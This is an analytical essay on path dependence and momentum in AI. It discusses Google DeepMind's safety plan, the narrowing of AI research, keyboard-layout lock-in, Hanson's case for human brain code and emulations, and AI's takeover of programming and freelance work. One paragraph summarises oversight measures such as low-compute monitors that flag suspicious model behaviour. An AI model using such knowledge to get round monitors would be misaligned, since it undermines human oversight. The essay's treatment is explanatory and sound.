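Changing from attention to recurrent layers matters a great deal to the people who build models, but it would not count as a new approach under the definition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI that matches highly skilled people at most non-physical tasks. The paper defines the current approach as using ever more computing power and data, turning them into abilities through learning and search, and finding methods that do this more efficiently. Every model in the comparison above fits that definition.

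The plan assumes that this approach will remain dominant for the foreseeable future. Its first three claims are that computing power, data and better methods have driven progress, that all three can keep growing until about 2030, and that this growth will keep making AI more capable. The next three are reasons a rival approach is unlikely to take over.

Claim 4 is that the current approach has a first-mover advantage in money and expertise. The computing power used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year for 14 years, and developers had committed to data centres and chips that would be expensive to adapt to anything else. Universities and companies had trained a large workforce in the relevant skills. In 2023, AI courses on the teaching website Coursera had 6.8 million enrolments.

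Claim 5 is that people have less reason to invest in alternatives while the current approach keeps improving. Unproven research is riskier and takes longer to pay off, and a successful alternative could make a company's existing equipment much less valuable. Claim 6 is that no mature alternative shows similar promise. Shah and colleagues say an alternative could be, for example, a system that hardly uses learning or an emulation of a person, for which they cite Hanson.

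Claims 4 and 5 describe Hanson's momentum at the scale of an industry. Claim 6 is weaker evidence than it appears, because it is partly a result of the other two. If nobody funds alternatives, there won't be any mature ones, however good they might have become. Claim 6 is still useful for forecasting the next few years, since an undeveloped approach will take time to catch up.

Shah and colleagues also give the counterargument that rising costs make cheaper alternatives more attractive. They cite an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024, or about 1,100-fold in total. Suppose a new method costs $500 million to develop and cuts training costs by 30%. If a training run costs $10 million, the method saves $3 million a run and pays for itself after 167 runs, but if a run costs $1 billion, it pays for itself after two.

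But the cost of developing the method may rise as well. MiniMax's experience suggests that some faults appear only in large models, so a convincing trial may have to be nearly as large as the training run it is meant to make cheaper. Shah and colleagues still expect the current approach to attract most of the investment. The counterargument seems strongest for changes that developers can test one part at a time, such as hybrids. Developers of a completely different approach would have to pay for a large trial before the approach had earned them anything.

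The safety plan depends on this forecast because many of its methods are designed for systems that learn. A system that learns from feedback needs someone to judge its actions correctly, so the plan relies on AI to help people judge work they couldn't assess alone. It also relies on training models on cases where they are likely to fail, and on monitors that need little compute and pass suspicious behaviour on for closer inspection. Some of its methods, such as restricting what a system can access, would be useful with almost any AI.

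The assumption could fail in two ways, with very different consequences. If progress within the current approach stalls, much of the research becomes less relevant, but the danger also shrinks. If a different approach takes over, AI could keep getting more capable while many of the planned protections no longer fit it. Shah and colleagues say they would then have to fundamentally reconsider their plan. Momentum therefore helps safety researchers by giving them a more predictable target, even if it also keeps a worse method in use.

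### Signs of narrowing

If AI developers mostly invest in what already works, AI research should become less varied. To test this, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) sorted AI papers from a large preprint website into topics and measured how evenly the papers were spread among them. Their paper, *A narrowing of AI research?*, first appeared in 2020, so it describes the field before ChatGPT. They found that diversity had stopped growing in the preceding years. Research involving companies tended to be less diverse and more influential than academic research. Companies also specialised in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power.

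Klinger and colleagues suggest that alternative methods are neglected partly because whoever keeps developing one bears the burden, while everyone benefits if it is later needed. Their results fit that explanation but don't show that the neglected methods were any good, since researchers also leave a topic when it stops producing results.

How much the field has narrowed depends on how finely one divides it. By 2026, deep learning was more dominant than ever, yet Tan and colleagues found that the designs of language models had become more diverse. Their study doesn't update Klinger's measurements, because it counts models instead of papers and covers only one part of AI. But it suggests that momentum can keep a broad approach in place while the methods within it change quickly.

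AI coding assistants could strengthen the momentum of popular programming languages and libraries (collections of ready-made code). Models learn from existing code, which contains many more examples of popular tools. If they recommend those tools, programmers write more code with them, and the next models learn from that code. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) also expects new path dependencies as AI takes over more of software production.

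Lukas Twist and colleagues measured the first step of this loop in 2025 by giving eight language models coding tasks that didn't specify a programming language. The models used Python for 90 to 97% of standard test problems. Python suits many of those problems, but the models also chose it most often, 58% of the time, to start new projects that it didn't suit well. They similarly preferred well-established libraries.

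This shows what models chose when nobody told them what to use, and a programmer can override the choice with one sentence. It also doesn't show that the whole loop works, which would take evidence that the models' choices changed what programmers used in later years. AI may also weaken momentum. An assistant that can translate a program into another language makes it easier to leave the popular one, and one that writes good low-level code could supply the software that hybrids lacked.

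### When is a lasting choice a mistake?

Even when momentum keeps a method in use, using it need not be a mistake. In the paper that gave the rule about running old equipment, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- In first-degree path dependence, an early choice affects what people do later, but nothing is lost because the choice was as good as any other.
- In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that when they made it.
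- In third-degree path dependence, people know or could know that a feasible alternative is better, even after counting the cost of getting there, and still don't take it.

Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate these three degrees of path dependence with VHS and Beta, two incompatible formats for home video recorders. If the formats were equally good, the victory of VHS was a case of first-degree path dependence. If Beta later proved better in a way early buyers couldn't foresee, it was second-degree. It was third-degree if most buyers preferred Beta from the start but each bought VHS because they didn't know the others felt the same. Liebowitz and Margolis don't believe VHS was worse.

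Only the third degree is an error that someone could have put right. The cost of organising a switch counts, so keeping VHS is not a third-degree error if getting millions of owners to change formats would have cost more than it was worth. Liebowitz and Margolis complain that other economists use common examples of the first two degrees to make the third seem plausible. A critic could reply that their definition makes the third degree almost impossible to find, since any failure to coordinate can be blamed on the cost of coordinating. The definition is still useful if someone can estimate that cost separately.

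The best-known candidate for a third-degree error is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in 1985 that a layout by August Dvorak was much better, but that few people learned it because few machines had it, and vice versa. He repeated a claim that typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout recovered the cost within ten days of starting. If that were true, almost every employer of typists was losing money by keeping QWERTY.

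Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this in a 1990 paper. The ten-day figure came from a US Navy experiment during the Second World War. They considered the experiment badly controlled, and Dvorak himself may have taken part in it. They gave more weight to Earle Strong's 1956 experiment for the US government, in which ten typists retraining on Dvorak needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further practice, these typists then improved more slowly than typists given extra training on QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters have questioned Strong's impartiality. Most later estimates put Dvorak's advantage at a few per cent. In *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995), Shalizi sides with David and cites Leonard West's tests as evidence that Dvorak is measurably faster.

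A faster keyboard layout may not be worth switching to. Suppose Dvorak is 5% faster and retraining takes 100 hours. Someone who types for four hours a day would save about 11 minutes a day and recover the retraining time after roughly 525 working days, or a little over two years. Someone who types for an hour a day would need about nine years. Dvorak machines are also no longer scarce, since most computers can switch to the layout in their settings, yet few people use it. For trained typists, then, QWERTY doesn't look like a third-degree error. Beginners have a better case for Dvorak because they have to learn a layout anyway, but they will still meet QWERTY on other people's keyboards.

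### Are any of the AI cases remediable errors?

To show that an AI method survives through a third-degree error, someone would have to know how good the rival would be with comparable investment, and whether the gain would cover new chips, software and training. They would also need to show that the people choosing could have known this, and that there was a practical way to organise and pay for the change. Few of the AI cases come close:

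| Case | Most likely degree | Main thing still to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect of neural networks until about 2012 | Second, perhaps third near the end | Whether the field could reasonably have recognised the value of graphics chips sooner |
| Neglect of capsule networks | Unknown | How well they work on chips that suit them |
| Full attention where a hybrid might be better | First or second | Whether hybrids still win at the largest sizes once their software is mature |
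| Python in projects that it doesn't suit | Third in some projects | Whether another language would have saved more than it cost |
| Deep learning as a whole | Unknown | Whether any alternative would be better with similar investment |

For most of the period before 2012, researchers who doubted neural networks were reasoning sensibly from the results they could get. Their doubt is harder to excuse in the last few years of that period, because researchers had already run neural networks on consumer graphics chips in work from 2004 and 2006 that Hooker cites. Following up those results quickly might have saved the field several years at little cost. But the important papers are easy to pick out afterwards, and researchers at the time had many other promising results to choose from.

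The coding assistants come closest to the definition. Twist and colleagues also asked the models which language would be best for each new project, and in 83% of the projects the models then used a different language from the one they had recommended. If the recommendation was right, the better language was known, available and easy to adopt at the start of a project. It may have been wrong, though, and a team that knows only Python could have good reason to ignore it. This sort of error is also easy enough to fix that it shouldn't last, provided the programmer notices the choice.

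For deep learning as a whole, the most plausible error is failing to test alternatives, which could be a mistake even if deep learning is the best approach. Suppose a $20 million trial has a 5% chance of finding a method that would save the industry $1 billion. The trial is worth $50 million on average, so someone should run it. But a company that expects to keep only a fifth of the savings would value the trial at $10 million and wouldn't fund it. A government or a group of companies could pay for it instead. If the chance of success is only 1%, however, the trial is worth $10 million to everyone together, and refusing to fund it is the right decision. The people best able to judge whether the chance is 5% or 1% are mostly experts in the current approach who, according to Sutton, are also psychologically committed to it.

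## Will human brain code keep its tasks?

The experts' commitment to deep learning affects which kind of artificial code does a task. Hanson also wants to know how many tasks artificial code of any kind will take from human brains, and he doubts that it must take them all. He makes his case mainly in *A Tangled Task Future*, on Overcoming Bias, and it has four premises:

- Brains are the installed system, and people have fitted language, law, firms and tools to them.
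- The many mental tools in a brain work together better than those in almost any software.
- Large old systems often survive because nobody has enough reason to redesign them.
- Emulation would let brain code run on artificial hardware, which would remove its main handicap.

He concludes that descendants of human minds may have a long future as workers, especially in tangled tasks (those closely connected to many others) and near the top of organisations. He is arguing against people who find it obvious that brains must lose, and doesn't claim to know what software will do best in a trillion years.

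Hanson's "descendants" include minds with new modules attached that still keep the two most tangled networks of the human brain. One manages attention, working memory and decisions, and the other manages mind-wandering, long-term memory and self-reflection. A reader of Hanson's *Can Human-Like Software Win?* thought that firms would change much more, since an em on a help line wouldn't need to take offence at insults and an em programmer wouldn't need a wish for glory. Hanson has agreed elsewhere that people would try to pare ems down to the cheapest useful unit. Removing more would make it easier for a descendant of a brain to keep a task, but would also make that descendant less like a person.

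### An interface can outlast the brain behind it

People have clearly fitted the world to human brains. A firm that replaced its clerks with ems would need few other changes, because the ems could read the same emails, follow the same manuals and understand the same contracts. Hanson expects workers in the far future to use recognisable descendants of natural language and contract law.

People often keep an interface after replacing the thing they made it for, as they kept the QWERTY layout after replacing the typewriter. Language models can read and write the language that people developed for each other, so a firm can replace a clerk with a model and keep using email as before. Language may last as long as Hanson expects without giving brains any advantage over a rival that also uses it.

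Some of the fit, such as legal responsibility and audit rules that require a named person, still belongs only to people. But these rules do more to keep people signing off on the work than to keep them doing it. A manager who approves 400 payments in an eight-hour day, all already checked by a model, follows the rules but spends just over a minute on each.

### Is the brain still better integrated?

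Hanson thinks evolution had to make a limited set of mental tools work together very well, because brains had no room for more. He observed that people had written software substitutes for each of the brain's abilities but had little idea how to combine them. One reader instead saw the brain's dense wiring as a mess, like a telephone exchange that connects every customer directly to every other. The wiring alone can't settle which view is right. Behaviour is better evidence, and at the time it favoured Hanson, because a clerk could read a letter, notice that a date looked wrong, work out the amount owed and phone the supplier, while no program could do all four.

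Language models have removed much of that advantage. Nobody wrote a reading program, an arithmetic program and a letter-writing program and then joined them together. Training produced all of these abilities in one network. Several of Hanson's other statements about artificial code also need updating:

| Hanson's statement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No artificial code comes near the brain's generality, whatever the hardware or effort | No longer true: single models write software, prove theorems and complete many kinds of freelance project |
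| Only a few parts of artificial code come from statistical analysis of large datasets | No longer true |
| Most artificial code calculates one thing at a time | No longer true of the neural networks that now do much of the work |
| People can't combine substitutes for the brain's abilities into a well-integrated whole | Largely out of date for work on a computer, still mostly true of robots |
| Code that other code writes is less well organised and rots sooner | Supported where agents work alone, unproven elsewhere |
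| Brains earn far more than artificial code | Still true |

The last statement holds by a wide margin. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, or many trillions of dollars a year (International Business Times, 2026, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*). OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*).

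Pay is a poor measure of how many tasks brains have kept, though. Suppose a job consists of five tasks that each take a person an hour, and software takes over four of them at almost no cost. The person's remaining hour still accounts for nearly the whole cost of the job, even though brain code now does only one of the five tasks. Hanson's comparison of earnings could therefore stay true even after software has taken over most tasks.

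### When a legacy system is worth replacing

Old systems do survive for the reason Hanson gives. Suppose a bank spends $200,000 a year on an old program, and a replacement would cost $5 million to build. Even if the replacement cost nothing to run, the bank would need 25 years to recover the $5 million.

The costs and savings are very different for brain code. A million clerks who earn $50,000 each cost their employers $50 billion a year. If a developer spent $10 billion on a model that cut this bill by a fifth, the savings would cover the development in one year. If fitting the model into each workplace cost another $20,000 per clerk, the savings would cover both costs in three years. Brain code is entrenched because so many firms use it, but this also lets a developer spread the cost of one replacement over an enormous number of customers, which is rarely possible with legacy software.

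Legacy systems also disappear when their owners do. In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, Hanson observes that half of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, wasn't on the list 20 years earlier. He takes this as a sign of health, because society keeps replacing old firms that have rotted. This turnover also shortens the life of the systems those firms were used to, because their replacements have no old system to keep.

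### The race between AI and emulation

The most serious objection is to the premise about emulation. The reader of Hanson's blog expected engineered software to fill most niches in the economy before the first em arrives. In that case, brain code would have to displace software that already does the tasks.

How much this matters depends on two speeds that nobody knows. Suppose that artificial code takes over a fixed share of the tasks that brains still do each year. The table shows what proportion of today's human tasks would still belong to brains when ems arrived:

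| Share of remaining tasks lost each year | Ems arrive in 10 years | In 30 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 3% | 74% | 40% | 5% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | Almost none |

Assuming a fixed share probably overstates the later losses, because the most tangled tasks should be the hardest to take over. The table also leaves out new tasks people take up.

Another reader predicted that ems would be expensive at first, so for some years living people would be cheaper and would have every reason to automate what they could. Tasks that people do often, and that software does as well as a brain, would stay with software. Ems might take back only a few tasks that software can do, but very slowly.

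In a 2026 interview, Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, Hanson said the world of *The Age of Em* may come later than he had hoped, because he thinks modern culture has stopped adapting well and civilisation is heading for a decline. He still sees a "substantial chance" that the first human-level AI will be an em. A decline would slow other AI research too, so it wouldn't necessarily change which comes first. But firms could keep applying the AI they already had to more tasks during a decline, while ems couldn't take on any tasks until someone built one.

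Ems that arrived late would still have some advantages. Much of the investment in artificial code goes out of date within a few years, so ems would have to match recent work rather than a century of it. Very few people would also need to be scanned. Accounting skill fades if people stop practising it, but copies of one excellent accountant could supply every firm in the world, so the profession would have to vanish almost completely before ems lost access to its skills.

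These advantages would help most in the tasks that people still did when ems arrived. In other tasks, an em would have to work with programs that exchange exact data and no longer depend on people reading messages. Hanson's argument therefore depends on the order of events more than he acknowledges. It is strong if ems arrive while people still do most tangled tasks, but weak if they arrive a generation later.

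### Betting on a kind of code that nobody has seen

Ems might also lose to a kind of software that doesn't exist yet. On 24 August 2017, Hanson asked his Twitter followers to assume that software will fill the distant future and say which current kind most of it will resemble. The next day he asked them to assume that all of it will resemble either brains or the software people write now, and say which will win where. Most of the pessimism about brains came from people who expected entirely new categories of software. Only a quarter of respondents thought brains would lose badly to familiar software.

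Hanson finds this combination odd. People who expect brains to lose usually say that other software could avoid human biases, remember more reliably, communicate more widely and modify itself more easily. Familiar software already has many of these advantages, so they are also reasons to expect it to beat brains. Most of his followers didn't expect that, so he concludes that their real reason was a general belief that the space of possible software is huge and competition will eventually find something better.

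That belief can be reasonable even if nobody can say which kind of software will succeed. Suppose there are 20 undiscovered kinds, each with an independent 5% chance of eventually beating brains at most tasks. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If the lack of past investment that Hanson stresses cuts each kind's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 33%. The same handicap therefore protects brains less when they have many potential competitors.

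An informal poll of one economist's followers measured only their beliefs, but those beliefs have turned out partly right. Trained networks existed in 2017, but hardly any office relied on them to write its letters. If such networks count as a separate kind of code, then a new kind has already taken tasks from both brains and hand-written programs.

### What Hanson has said since

Hanson's forecasts have shortened only somewhat as the technology has advanced. In September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He argued that most innovation consists of many small steps, so if the field had come only halfway in 70 years, it was unlikely to cover the rest in five. He also compared the excitement of the time to earlier booms, which had also begun with impressive demonstrations. The topics of his February 2024 conversation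 on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* included human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years and the comparison between brains and legacy software.

He told Info-Tech in 2026 that the current boom probably isn't the last one. He expects spending on software to triple, with a fifth of the total going to AI companies and making up about half of their revenue. The rest of the software industry would then receive 2.4 times what the whole industry receives now. He thinks most jobs outside software are safe for now, although AI will do parts of them.

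In 2025, he said in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* that a programmer whom AI makes ten times as productive should earn much more, because demand for software is "almost limitless". But a year later, he expected that most of today's software engineers would not be good enough to manage AIs, so the gains might go to a few stars.

Whether programmers as a group gain depends on how much more software people buy. Suppose each programmer produces ten times as much, the price of software falls to a tenth and spending triples. People then buy 30 times as much software, which takes three times as many hours of human work. If each programmer produced 45 times as much and people still bought 30 times as much, the hours would fall to two thirds of their original level. *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* describes a similar turning point, where automation first lets the same workers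 make more, then lets fewer workers make the same amount once customers want little more of the product. The modest rise in releases among developers who use AI agents suggests that something other than the speed of writing code already limits how much new software reaches customers.

Hanson also accepts that AIs will eventually run the world. He counts ems as a kind of AI, so he could be right whether or not those AIs run on brain code. His other forecasts are harder to reconcile with his hopes for ems. He thinks another boom in about 30 years might produce machines that fully replace people. If ems are also coming later than he once hoped, they have less chance of arriving first.

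### Programming as a test

If past investment helps human brains keep any task, it should help them keep programming. The work is tangled, because a change in one part of a program can break many others. Universities and firms have also spent decades training people to do it.

Even so, the writing of code moved to AI very fast. According to *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, in 2025 a company could judge software engineers by how well they wrote code, and in 2026 it had to judge them by something else. Infobae (2026), in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, reports figures from a securities filing by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level.

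Anthropic is an extreme case. Its engineers get new models first, know better than most how to use them, and work for a company that gains from showing what Claude can do. You also can't tell from a count of contributions who decided what the code should do, and 45 times as much code doesn't mean 45 times as much useful software. But the figure shows that decades of investment in human programmers need not keep AI from taking over their work for long. Much of that investment was in public code, tests and review systems, which AI could use as well as people could.

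People have kept the parts of the job that surround writing code. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work. Willison (2026), in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, says the bottleneck has moved to testing. Someone also has to decide which software is worth making and settle disagreements between departments that want different things from it. These tasks are more tangled than writing a function from a clear description, so the order in which AI has taken over parts of the job fits Hanson's prediction.

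AI is moving into some of the higher-level work too. In a post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic (2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. In a harder test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. Human brains still seem to have an advantage in finding new ideas, but their hold on directing research weakened noticeably in six months.

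### Do fewer people learn to program?

Investment in human programmers used to renew itself. Firms hired beginners for simple work, the beginners became experts, and their salaries attracted more students to programming. If AI does the simple work, firms might hire fewer beginners. Students would then choose other subjects, and ten years later firms would have fewer experts and more reason to rely on AI.

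Recent figures fit the first steps. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed US jobs was 19% below that of their peers. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. The fall over two years was 18%, which implies a fall of about 7% the year before. Graduate enrolment in the field fell by 27% over the same two years.

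The evidence that AI caused the fall in hiring is mixed. The employment gap covers all highly exposed jobs, not only programming, and the study found no widespread displacement. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found no clear fall in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics (2026) in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. The causes of that drop may also explain some of the fall in exposed jobs.

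Students may be responding to the news as much as to actual vacancies. Press reports attribute the fall in enrolment to AI and the loss of entry-level jobs, and a student who believes them has reason to choose another subject even if the reports are exaggerated. The loop could therefore be stronger than the hiring data alone would suggest.

Even so, the loop is slow. Suppose the four classes enrolled at a time used to be the same size, and the two newest account for the whole 18% fall. Each of those two would be about 36% smaller. If every later class stays that small and people program for 35 years, the number of programmers would fall by about 10% after ten years of smaller graduating classes. Experts might also become scarce enough for their pay to rise, which would draw some students back.

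A shortage of trained people therefore can't explain why AI took over so much code-writing between 2025 and 2026. The main effect of losing human investment would come later, by making the change harder to reverse. If AI disappointed its users in the 2040s, or became much more expensive, firms that wanted to return the work to people would find fewer who could do it.

### A measure across freelance work

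Programming could be unusual, because a computer can check much of a programmer's work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on a wider range of work. It gave them freelance projects that clients had paid for and measured how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded in 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

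A rise like that can come from a fairly modest improvement in reliability. Suppose a project takes ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An AI that gets each step right 69% of the time completes about 2.5% of projects, and one that gets each step right 91.5% of the time completes about 41%. To complete 90%, it would need to get each step right about 99% of the time, making an eighth as many mistakes as at 91.5%. The next part of the rise could therefore take longer than the last, or go just as quickly if errors keep falling at the same rate.

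The index probably makes human work look easier to replace than it is. A client can describe a freelance project to a stranger and wait for the finished product, so the project can't be very tangled with everything else the client does. By Hanson's reasoning, such projects should be among the first that humans lose. An employee who spends half the day finding out what colleagues need does work that would be hard to put into a brief.

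Firms also don't use AI for everything it can do. Gallup (2026) found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that only 16% of US employees used AI at work daily in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the rest have jobs that AI can't yet help with. But switching costs would reduce use even where AI can already do the work.

### When brains lose tasks, and whether they lose them all

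Past investment is a better guide to when human brains will lose tasks than to whether they will. It suggests that brains will keep a task longer if its exceptions are rare and serious, its results are slow to check, and many other human tasks depend on it. The delay can still be short if AI's costs fall quickly.

Whether human brains keep their tasks in the long run depends mainly on how good AI becomes. If AI stopped improving when it was 5% cheaper than people at a task, the savings might never cover the cost of switching, and brains could keep the task indefinitely. If it became ten times cheaper, almost no switching cost would be high enough for brains to keep the task. Where customers insist on a human being, people could keep the task even if nobody had ever invested in human skill at it, so its staying with people would not be evidence of momentum.

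Jones (2026) draws a similar distinction in the economics of growth. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese version of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. People improve slowly, so the tasks they still do limit the gains from the tasks machines do. Jones, who has been on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic since the end of June 2026, expects this to slow AI's effects but not cancel them. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. He thinks growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links.

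Faster growth would also shorten Hanson's forecast in years. When he says that brain code may have a long future, he measures that future in doublings of the economy. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, so ten doublings take about 350 years. At 5% a year, they take about 140. Hanson has suggested that an economy of ems might double every month, in which case brain code could keep its tasks for ten doublings, as he hopes, but still lose them all within a year.
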